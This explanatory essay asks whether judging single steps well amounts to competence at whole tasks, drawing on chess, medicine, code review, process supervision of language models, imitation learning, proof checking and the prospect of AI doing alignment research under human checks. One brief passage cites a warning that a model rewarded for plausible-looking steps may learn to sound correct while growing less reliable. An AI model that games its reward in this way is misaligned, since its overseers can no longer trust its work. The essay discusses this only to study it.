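# How good judgment of individual actions relates to competence at whole tasks

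## What it means to judge a step rather than do a task

Judging one step of a task and doing the whole task are different abilities, and people often have the first without the second. Chess spectators who could not beat a master can sometimes see that the master has just blundered. Wherever people check others' work, it matters how far this ability extends and whether work made entirely of approved steps is good. These questions have become practical in artificial intelligence, where companies train language models (programs that produce text, including mathematical solutions and computer code) partly on judgments of single steps. The models now take on work that some of their overseers could not do themselves.

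### Four judges

In October 1956, in New York, the American master Donald Byrne moved the same bishop for a second time when he should have been bringing his king to safety. Annotators mark the move with a "?", the usual sign that they consider a move a mistake. They know that Byrne lost the game to the 13-year-old Bobby Fischer, which exposes them to *outcome bias*, judging a decision by its result rather than by what the person making it could have known.

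A second case comes from medicine, where a patient asks another doctor about a treatment the first has proposed. The second doctor could have done the first one's job. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* defines a second opinion as a fresh evaluation of the diagnosis, the treatment or both by an independent doctor from the same field. In *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, Jahanzeb (2026) likewise describes patients consulting a physician of the same specialty, often intending to return to the first one afterwards.

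At Google, another engineer must mark almost every change to the company's code "looks good to me". In doing so, the reviewer vouches that the code does what its author claims and that other engineers can understand it. Any engineer may give this mark, but an owner of that part of the code and someone trained in the programming language's house style must also approve the change. One person can fill all these roles. Google encourages reviewers to accept an imperfect change if it improves the code, rather than hold out for the design they would have chosen.

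The last and newest case is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company OpenAI. People read mathematical solutions that a language model had written and marked each line positive, negative or neutral. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they would not be tied to one method. Before starting the main work, they had to agree with the researchers' verdicts on at least 75% of a set of test questions. The project kept about 800,000 of their labels, on 75,000 solutions.

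A *step* is one action or one line of reasoning within a longer task. The *performer* carries out the task, and the *judge* decides whether a step is good. Each can be a person, program or model.

| | Performer | Judge | Step | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Byrne | annotator | one move | winning the game |
| Medicine | first doctor | second doctor | a diagnosis or choice of treatment | the patient's recovery |
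| Software | author of the change | reviewer | one change | a program that works and that others can maintain |
| Mathematics | language model | labeller | one line | a correct solution |

The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of choice. A change that is one step in developing a large program may have been a whole week's task for the programmer who wrote it. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, note that researchers often split a model's reasoning into steps at sentence ends or blank lines, which can make the steps very uneven in size.

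The annotator has hindsight, the labeller has the answer, and the second doctor has the same training as the first. These advantages may partly explain why a judge does well, so none of these judges is a pure example of someone who judges well what they cannot do.

### Correct steps and useful steps

A step can be good in two senses. It has *local correctness* if it is valid given what came before it, regardless of what follows. Its *contribution* is how much it changes the chance that the whole task succeeds.

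Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers a problem in which the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. Calling the numerator x, a solver soon reaches 5x = 6x − 14. Subtracting 5x from both sides then gives x = 14, which solves the problem. If the solver instead doubles both sides and writes 10x = 12x − 28, the step is correct but brings the solution no closer.

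The labelling instructions had a category for such lines. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, and positive only if it also made progress. Early in the project, the researchers built solutions from steps that labellers had accepted one at a time. Many of these solutions got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps.

An example of the opposite comes from chess. Five moves after his mistake, Byrne attacked Fischer's queen. Fischer gave check with a rook, then moved a bishop and left the queen under attack. A judge who looks no further than the next capture would think Fischer was giving away his strongest piece. Byrne took the queen, but Fischer got a rook, two bishops and a pawn in return, and checkmated him on move 41. Annotators usually give the bishop move two exclamation marks, the symbol for a brilliant move.

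Beyond whether a move is legal, little in chess can be judged correct locally. A judge who can't see far ahead has only rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen, and these fail on some of the best moves. Whether ordinary players find a move brilliant even seems to depend on this. *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) found that moves are predicted to seem less brilliant when a weak and a strong program both rate them highly.

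Lee and Hockenmaier use the terms validity and utility for much the same distinction, and stress that neither guarantees the other. A solution can also contain a faulty step and still reach the correct answer. In the hardest set of problems in *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of whether models can find errors in mathematical solutions, 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a faulty step.

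Whether a step is correct also becomes unclear after an earlier error, as when line 5 follows properly from a false line 4. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls the correctness of such a step ill-defined. It instead labels the solution up to each line, and counts it as wrong if it includes the first error, even if the later reasoning is sound. For most of their project, Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first bad line.

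Contribution has a formula. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, take the chance of reaching the right answer after a step and subtract the chance before it:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here, s is the work so far, a is the new step, V(s) is the chance of success from s, and Q(s, a) is the chance of success after adding a. A researcher estimates these chances by having some model finish the work many times from each point and counting the successes. If the model succeeds 4 times in 10 before the step and 6 times in 10 after it, the step's contribution is +0.2.

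The number therefore depends on the *continuation*, meaning whoever or whatever carries on after the step. Setlur and colleagues give the example of a step that only restates the question. A very capable model succeeds with or without it, so the step scores zero. But that model may also succeed without a step that makes real progress, so that step scores about zero too. A very weak model fails after almost any step, so nearly every step scores zero as well. Only a continuation of middling ability, relative to the problem, separates the steps clearly. I would not read too much into a step's value unless the source also states who or what would continue from it.

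Lichess, a chess website, scores moves in a similar way. The chess program Stockfish rates each position in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, and Lichess converts the rating c into a percentage chance of winning:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1)

A move's score then depends on how far it lowers that percentage. Losing 300 centipawns in an equal position cuts the player's chances from 50% to about 25%, while the same loss by a player who is ten pawns ahead lowers the chances by less than five percentage points. Because Stockfish's rating already assumes that the best move will follow, no move can raise the chances, and Lichess notes that by the program's measure "good moves don't exist". On this scale Fischer's bishop move could at best score zero, and it was good because the alternatives would have lowered his chances. The percentage also depends on how well the rest of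 the game is played. Lichess fitted its formula to games among players rated 2300, far above the average club member, so a beginner who took over Fischer's position might well have lost.

For *agents*, models that act on a computer or phone over many steps, a step's contribution to the task is often the only standard available for judging it. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent's actions are not clearly right or wrong. An agent that wants to post a comment may first have to leave the page and log in, a necessary step that looks like a move away from the goal. A click on the wrong button may do almost no harm if the agent can go back. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) accordingly describes using a language model to classify each of a phone agent's actions as necessary, harmless but useless, or pushing the task off course.

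### Scoring the judge

A judge's *catch rate* is the share of bad steps the judge flags as bad, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of good steps wrongly flagged as bad. A judge can get a 100% catch rate by flagging every step, or a false alarm rate of zero by flagging none, so both rates are needed. Flagging steps by coin toss makes the two rates about equal, so a judge shows skill only when the catch rate is higher than the false alarm rate.

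Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can mislead when most steps are good. Suppose a task has 100 steps, 90 good and 10 bad. A judge who approves every step without reading it is right 90 times. A second judge reads carefully, catches 8 of the 10 bad steps and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 good ones. The second judge is right only 80 times and so scores lower, even though the first catches no bad steps at all.

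The labels that Lightman and colleagues collected show how large the effect can be. Of the labelled steps, 73.1% were correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions ended correctly. Someone who approved every line would have agreed with nearly three quarters of the verdicts while passing every failed solution. (The researchers had deliberately picked out convincing solutions with wrong answers, so the proportions say little about the model's ordinary work.)

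According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), *ProcessBench* scores a judge by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions, a, and its accuracy on fully correct solutions, b. The score is 2ab/(a + b), so a judge who approves everything has a = 0 and scores zero.

Judgments of each step can also be used to train a model. This is called *process supervision*, in contrast to *outcome supervision*, which trains the model on the final result alone.

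Human verdicts are expensive, so developers who use process supervision often train a *process reward model* to score each step of another model's work. The name covers both meanings of "good". *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it for models that predict whether a step is correct, and notes that other researchers use it for models that predict whether the work so far will lead to a correct answer. Two process reward models can therefore score 10x = 12x − 28 differently, and both scores can be correct.

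### Two questions and the evidence for them

Can someone who cannot do a task tell good steps from bad, and do steps judged good produce a good result? In principle, a perfect judge of steps could do the whole task by trying steps until one passed, so the first question is about imperfect judges and where they make errors. As for the second, the task may fail even when an excellent judge has approved the steps. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall it cannot pass. The agent earns full marks for its process even though the user doesn't get the product.

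Evidence on the first question is clearest where researchers already have a reliable answer for each step. Chess programs provide such answers, and *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) uses them to check language models' commentary on chess moves, counting a failure when the commentary does not call a losing move bad. Most kinds of work have no such answers. Researchers can create partial ones by planting faults, such as bugs in a program, and then count how many of them reviewers find. The resulting catch rate covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

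Comparing two opinions on the same case requires no answer key, but it proves less than checking them against one. Jahanzeb's review found that second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in up to 69% of cancer cases, with wide variation between studies. A change shows that two doctors differed, but not which was right or whether the patient did better as a result.

Researchers can test whether good steps lead to good outcomes by comparing ratings of the work with its results, such as marks for a surgeon's technique with what later happened to the patients. A link between the two is some evidence that they do, though surgeons with higher marks may also have had easier cases or better hospitals. Language models allow tighter control, because a researcher can give the same model a problem to solve and then someone else's solution to judge, thousands of times. Training experiments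 also test how reliable a judge's ratings remain when a model is rewarded for scoring well on them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable, a danger that no test on a fixed set of steps can reveal. Records of agents at work come closest to the oversight that companies practise, but they are the hardest to interpret because nobody knows how many bad steps went through unnoticed.

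## Why a perfect judge of steps could do the whole task

Someone who could always tell which available step is best would need no further skill to do the task. They could take that step, look at the new situation, pick the best step again and carry on to the end. A chess player with this ability would play perfectly without ever making a plan. The argument has four premises:

1. In every situation, the judge gets to consider every available action.
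2. The judge ranks these actions correctly by how likely the whole task is to succeed after each of them.
3. The judge can do this in any situation that comes up, however unfamiliar.
4. The judge goes on choosing until the task ends.

If all four hold, always taking the top-ranked action gives the best possible chance of success. Real judges fall short on at least one of them, which is why people can judge steps well and still be unable to do the task.

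The second premise is about contribution. Someone who could judge only local correctness might go on choosing correct but useless steps forever.

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, give a simple version of the argument for writing text. Their ideal judge answers one question about an unfinished text: can it still become an acceptable answer? A program with access to this judge can write the answer one character at a time, trying each character in the alphabet until the judge says yes. An answer of 50 characters from a 26-letter alphabet takes at most 26 × 50 = 1,300 questions, and the program needs to know nothing about the subject. (Without the judge, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.)

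In chess, a neural network trained to judge single moves can play whole games well. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on 15.3 billion scored moves to predict the winning chances that the chess program Stockfish gives each legal move. The network played whichever move it scored highest, without looking further ahead. In fast games on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the scores. Newer networks also play at grandmaster level without search, including the one in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), but that one picks moves directly instead of scoring them.

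Ruoss and colleagues also had a problem with tied scores. They recorded a 100% chance of winning whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, whether it took three moves or five. In completely won positions, the network therefore sometimes switched between winning plans, and it could end up drawing or even losing. To avoid this, they had Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%. In theory, a deadline solves the problem. If the task must end after a fixed number of steps, and the judge accounts for how many are left, a move that wastes the last chance to win gets a lower score.

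### How small losses add up

Let V\*(s) be the chance of completing the task from situation s if every later step is the best one available. Let Q\*(s, a) be the chance of completing it after taking action a in situation s and then continuing with the best steps. The best action has the highest Q\*, so

V\*(s) = the largest Q\*(s, a) among the available actions.

The difference V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) is the value lost by taking action a in state s instead of a best action. It is zero if a is itself a best action and positive otherwise. It equals the step's contribution with the sign reversed, when the best possible performer completes the rest of the task.

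Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result about these costs that researchers call the *performance difference lemma*. Applied to a task with a fixed number of steps, it is

best possible chance − performer's chance = average total of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the situations the performer actually meets.

The proof is short. Call the situations s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T, where T is the number of steps. When the task is over, V\*(s_T) is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the average of V\*(s_T) over many attempts is the performer's success rate. V\*(s₀) is the best possible success rate. The drop from one to the other is the sum of the drops at each step:

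V\*(s₀) − V\*(s_T) = [V\*(s₀) − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₁) − V\*(s₂)] + … + [V\*(s_T₋₁) − V\*(s_T)]

The values between the first and the last cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Luck can make the next situation better or worse than expected, but its average value is Q\*(s, a) by definition. Replacing each next value with Q\* gives the lemma.

For example, suppose the best performer would succeed 90% of the time at a three-step task. Another performer's first step always lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, the second doesn't change it, and the third lowers it by 10 points. This performer succeeds 75% of the time.

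Kakade and Langford's own version of the lemma covers tasks with no fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, works through it line by line and leaves the fixed-length version as an exercise. The lemma also compares any two performers, so the standard need not be perfect play. A coach might know only how well a particular pupil would do after each move. If the pupil always switches to a move that is at least as good by that measure, the pupil's results cannot get worse, though they may never become perfect. But Kakade and Langford warn that switching to choices that are better in most situations but not all can make performance much worse. They propose using the new choices only some of the time.

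The lemma also shows how accurate a judge has to be. Suppose the judge gives every action a score within e of its true Q\*, and the performer takes the action with the highest score. At worst, the judge has overrated that action by e and underrated the best action by e, so the chosen action is at most 2e worse than the best. Over T steps, the total loss is at most 2eT.

For a task of T = 50 steps and a judge whose estimates are off by at most e = 0.001, the loss in success probability is at most 2 × 0.001 × 50 = 0.1. If the best performer always succeeds, one who follows this judge succeeds at least 90% of the time. A judge whose every estimate is within one percentage point of the truth (e = 0.01) would still be extraordinarily good, but the limit on the loss is then 1, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

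The actual loss can be much smaller than 2eT, since a judge would have to make the worst possible pair of errors at every step to reach it. But the errors do not simply average out, because a performer who always takes the top-scored action will tend to pick actions the judge has overrated.

The damage from the judge's errors also depends on whether the performer can go back. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge whose scores are right but come one step late. The task is to write a string of zeros and ones, with a higher reward for more ones, and the judge's score for a string ignores its last digit. A zero and a one therefore get the same score as the next digit, so the performer chooses between them at random. One digit later, the score shows whether that choice was good, and a performer who can erase digits can undo a bad one. The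 paper's method sometimes takes a step back, with a probability that depends on the judge's scores. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of errors, the damage under this method doesn't grow with the length of the work.

### A judge who only approves or flags

In most real oversight the judge does not choose the steps. A performer proposes a step, and the judge approves it or flags it as bad. A simple calculation shows how much this helps, under four assumptions:

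- each step has a 2% chance of being bad, whatever happened before;
- the judge catches 80% of bad steps, also independently each time;
- any bad step that gets through ruins the task;
- the performer replaces every bad step that the judge catches with a good one.

Without a judge, the chance of completing 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. With the judge, a fifth of the bad steps get through, so the risk per step falls from 2% to 0.4% and the chance of completing all 50 rises to 0.996⁵⁰, or 82%. Over 500 steps, however, the chance of success with the same judge is 13%. To raise it to 82%, the judge would have to catch 98% of the bad steps.

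| Length of task | No judge | 80% catch rate | 98% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 500 steps | 0.004% | 13% | 82% |

The unaided performer in this example picks a good step 98 times out of 100. Anyone who did as well on a test of step judgment would look very capable, but would still fail nearly two thirds of the 50-step tasks.

False alarms add to the work. Suppose the judge also flags 5% of the good steps. On average, 1,000 steps include 20 bad ones, of which the judge catches 16, and 980 good ones, of which it flags 49. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about a quarter, are real. If every alarm takes equally long to investigate, about three quarters of that time is spent on good steps. People who have learned that most alarms are false may also start approving flagged steps without checking them, which would lower the catch rate.

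*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of calculation to find how long a task a model can complete. If each step is right with probability p, the chance of completing the task falls to 50% at ln 0.5 / ln p steps. In the example above, that is about 34 steps without the judge and 173 with it. An 80% catch rate makes this length about five times greater for any task that meets the assumptions.

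Those assumptions are strong, and independence matters most. A judge could also have an 80% catch rate by catching every bad step in four tasks out of five and none in the fifth. With this judge, about 80% of 500-step tasks would succeed instead of 13%. A catch rate measured across many tasks is therefore not enough to predict how many whole tasks will succeed.

The performer's errors may not be independent either. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as the words arrived one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without writing out any reasoning, even the best had less than a 50% chance of a flawless run by the 15th turn. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more they planted, the less accurate the models were on later turns,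 though models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect. Where the effect does occur, catching an error early would also prevent later ones, so a judge could help more than the simple calculation suggests.

Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a roughly constant rate, so that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one task would have a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. Ord withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the rate falls as a task continues.

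But differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry 50%. The average success rate is then 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and 43% on three-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to fall from 30% per hour to 24% and then 19%, although it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves of success against task length are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and that running the same task repeatedly can help. Zhao applied this method to results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. In an older set of results, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling failure rate for five leading models. In a newer set, the answer depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long the tasks take people. The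 method relies on assumptions that can't be checked with these data, so I would not treat the 13% above as a forecast for any real agent.

Finally, the errors the judge catches must be repairable. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's early errors can spread into its working record and its surroundings, and may be hard to undo. The paper's system saves copies of both, so that the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with what it learned from the failed attempt. This raised success rates in the paper's experiments, but it works only where the surroundings can be restored. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, the judge has to object before the agent acts.

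### How judgment and competence come apart

Even a perfect judge may be unable to do a task because the right step never comes to mind. A judge can consider every legal move in a chess position, since there are only about 30, but nobody can list every possible next line of a proof. A reader may recognize a line as brilliant without being able to think of it. The judge then depends on the performer's suggestions. Suppose each suggestion has a one in ten chance of being the right step, and the task needs 50 right steps in a row. With 20 independent suggestions per step, a perfect judge finishes the task about once in 650 attempts. With 100 suggestions per step, the same judge almost always finishes it. The amount of searching needed to find the right step varies greatly between kinds of task.

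A judge may also be good only in familiar situations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied the same problem in programs that learn to copy an expert, using a racing game as one of their tests. An expert driver rarely leaves the middle of the road, so the program sees few examples of what to do near the edge. When a small mistake takes it there, it makes more mistakes.

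Ross and Bagnell show that if a program errs at a rate of ε per step in the situations the expert meets, its total mistakes over T steps can grow with T²ε rather than εT. The program has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability of about ε, and after that mistake it may get all the remaining steps wrong. With T = 50 and ε = 0.001, the upper limit is 2.5 mistakes per attempt, compared with 0.05 if the error rate stayed at ε throughout.

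*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that total error grows only linearly with the length of the task when two conditions hold. The error rate must be measured in situations the program itself gets into, and the expert must be able to recover from any single mistake within a few steps. The paper's training method, DAgger, aims to meet the first condition. The program acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the program trains again on all the examples collected so far.

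The same reasoning applies to judges. The performance difference lemma adds up the loss from each action over the situations the performer actually meets. A judge who has proved reliable on masters' games may therefore be a poor guide for a novice, whose games soon reach positions that masters avoid. Botta and colleagues make a similar point about trained judges of text, whose accuracy probably depends on how unusual the unfinished text is.

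A step's worth also depends on how the player will continue, so a move that is right for a master can be wrong for a novice. For example, a sacrifice might give a master a 90% chance of winning and a novice 20%, while a quiet exchange gives the master 70% and the novice 50%. A judge who knows Q\* will recommend the sacrifice to both. That is good advice for the novice if he can ask the judge again before every later move, but not if he has to finish the game alone.

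Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* with teams of chess programs. Each team had a strong program and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decided which of them would play it. The weak program on both teams was Maia, which imitates human players and was set to about the level of the bottom fifth of players on Lichess. One team's strong program was Leela, which plays far better than any human. The other team's was a new program that took into account who might make the next two moves.

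In ordinary chess the new program scored only 14% against Leela, but in the team games its side scored 66.5%. By a strong engine's standard, its own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But its weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. The new program therefore gained more from its partner's next moves than it lost on its own. Some of the gain also came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. A team of two Maias did not get the same benefit, so being closer to the partner's level was not enough by itself.

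Some failures do not come from any single step. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) attributes the difficulty of long agent tasks to keeping many interdependent steps coherent, and reports that agents often lose track of what the task requires and what they have already done. An agent might write nine good sections of a report and leave out the tenth. A programmer might change a function to return metres while a colleague writes new code that expects feet. Each change works with the original program, but together they break it.

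The theory accounts for these failures. If the situation includes all the remaining work and time, V\* falls as soon as an omission can no longer be fixed. Suppose an agent has five steps left and five unmet requirements, each of which takes one step. If it spends the next step polishing a finished section, its chance of success drops from 1 to 0, however good the polishing is, but a judge who sees only that step will approve it.

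The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained had a weakness of this kind because its input described the current board and almost nothing about the moves that led to it. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, so a move that looks strong on the current board can turn a winning game into a draw. The researchers added a check for moves that would immediately cause a third repetition, but the network still could not plan to avoid being forced into one later.

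## When checking is easier than doing

A judge who could always pick out the best available step could do the whole task. Many real judges can tell only whether a finished answer is right. Such a judge could still do the task in principle by trying every possible answer until one passes, but this may take longer than the age of the universe. The time this search takes is the main reason checking can be so much easier than doing.

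### The cost of search

Suppose someone wants to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633. They can divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and will succeed at the 24th prime, which is 89. Someone who hears the answer, 89 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two primes with 1,000 digits each. A computer can check a proposed answer in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that. (There are about 4 × 10⁹⁹⁶ primes of that length. Mathematicians know better methods than trying them in turn, but none that is nearly fast enough on today's computers.)

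P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Factoring is in NP, but nobody knows whether it is in P. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. The closest result may be VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it in November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

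How long a search takes depends on what the judge can tell about unfinished work. With Botta and colleagues' ideal judge of unfinished text, finding a 50-letter answer takes at most 1,300 questions. A judge who recognises only the complete answer may have to look at 26⁵⁰ candidates (about 6 × 10⁷⁰). *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why a language model can recognise a better story than it usually writes. The model has to search a vast space of possible stories to write one, but not to compare two.

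Sometimes the checker has to do the searching. One input that makes a program fail is enough to show that it has a bug, and anyone can try that input. But the claim that a program has no bugs covers every possible input, and there may be too many to test. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, while checking that it works properly is quick. A person can quickly check that the photos load, but checking that the site has no security holes takes much longer.

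In the extreme case, a task can be easy to do but impossible to check. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will stop. NP excludes such tasks because, by definition, it contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. A proof that P and NP differ would therefore not show that checking is easier than doing in general.

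### Proof checkers

Mathematicians can have a program do some of their checking. In a language such as Lean, the writer of a proof spells out every step so that it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the program accepts or rejects each step. Bugs aside, the program makes no mistakes, and it needs no skill at finding proofs. Lean would accept the useless step 10x = 12x − 28 as readily as the step that solves the problem, because it checks only whether a step is correct, not whether it helps. This does no harm once a proof is complete.

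*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why such proofs are easy to check. Every step has one precise meaning, and the proof divides into parts that state their own assumptions and conclusions, so each part can be checked separately. Checking the steps settles whether the whole proof is right only because the rules cover every possible step and a chain of valid steps guarantees the result. Chess has complete rules about which moves are legal, but a player can lose without making an illegal move. For most of what an AI agent does on a computer, nobody has written complete rules for a good step.

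In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The proof shows that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, or about a hundred years of agent time if they all ran throughout. Because a computer has checked the proof, people can know the theorem is true without following the argument.

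Somebody still has to decide whether the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant. Without the word "smooth", for instance, the theorem would be trivial, because one could choose any flow that speeds up without limit and then calculate the force that would produce it. Lean would accept that proof too. Mathematicians also wanted to know whether the speeds can become infinite with no outside force, which is a different statement and needs its own proof. Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had released one that month, with heavy use of AI and in a computer-checkable version.

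A proof may also pass checking without any person understanding it. Feige notes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) that AI tools increasingly produce, with almost no help, work as good as the papers at leading conferences in theoretical computer science. One of these conferences, STOC, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. No author may submit more than five papers, and all submissions are public, with their authors named. The public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at earlier meetings.

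Most proofs are still written in ordinary language. Barkallah and colleagues note that translating research mathematics into a formal language can take experts months or years, although the Navier–Stokes proofs of 2026 came with computer-checkable versions. They tried an intermediate method. A language model rewrites a proof as short parts in plain language, each with its assumptions and conclusion, and then checks each part separately.

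One of their examples is a faulty solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution established early on that a certain set could not contain both a number and its negative, but later treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set containing 1 and −2 meets the first description but not the second. The model caught the error when the two statements were written out side by side. The researchers also tested the method on 100 research papers with 109 known errors. At any given level of precision (the share of flagged errors that were real), it found more of the known errors than the same model did when it read each proof as a whole. It still made mistakes, because a language model has to judge whether each part holds, and plain language has no complete set of rules.

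### Judges who cannot do the work

When judging a task takes little search but a lot of knowledge, people who do the task poorly may also judge it poorly. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that the skills needed to do something well are often the same ones needed to recognise when someone has done it well. In one of their experiments, 84 Cornell University students took a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with part underlined, and the student had to accept that part or choose one of four other wordings. The bottom quarter scored at the 10th percentile on average but guessed that they were at the 61st.

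Some weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter each graded five tests that other students had taken. For the top students, the average correlation between the grades they gave and the true scores was 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For the bottom students it was 0.37, which is less accurate but still better than guesswork. Seeing better answers than their own did not lead the bottom students to lower their opinion of how they had done.

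Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* (2002) that much of the gap between scores and self-ratings is statistical. If most people rate themselves somewhat above average whatever their score, the lowest scorers will overrate themselves the most. Bad luck also contributes to very low scores, so these scores make people look less able than they are. The objection has little effect on the grading result, which doesn't depend on self-ratings, but that result comes from only 36 students.

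The grammar test also gave students all five options, so a student who could recognise the right one would already have chosen it. Grading and answering were therefore nearly the same task, and the experiment provides little evidence about work in which the hard part is thinking of the answer.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that people can learn to make sound technical judgments about a field without practising it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) they attribute this to *interactional expertise*, a command of the field's language gained by spending a long time among its practitioners. They say that managers of scientific projects and reviewers of papers outside their own speciality often rely on it.

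Collins, Evans and colleagues tested the idea in *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006). A judge from a particular group questioned two hidden people, one who belonged to the group and one who pretended to. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, and judges with normal colour vision could not reliably tell which person was colour-blind. People without perfect pitch have usually had no such immersion, and judges with perfect pitch generally identified the pretenders.

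Collins, who had spent decades studying gravitational-wave physicists, then answered the same seven questions as one of them, and nine other researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven could not tell which set was the physicist's, and the other two picked Collins's. But the questions called for explanations in words. Passing such a test shows that someone can talk as physicists do, but it does not by itself show that they could find a mistake in a physicist's calculation.

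### The dispute over AI research

Some researchers hope AI models will do much of the work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, while people check the results. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls this a leading proposal for dealing with AI that is far more capable than people. Whether it works depends on how hard the research is to check.

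Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields. He points out that people who could never design a phone can tell which of two phones is better. He also cites peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. By his estimate, a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. But they would have agreed on 62.5% by chance if each had accepted a random quarter of the papers, which is roughly the usual share. Two committees can also agree on a paper and both be wrong about it.

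Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, similarly argues that building a good computer chip is far harder than checking whether a chip is good, at least for someone who can run programs on it.

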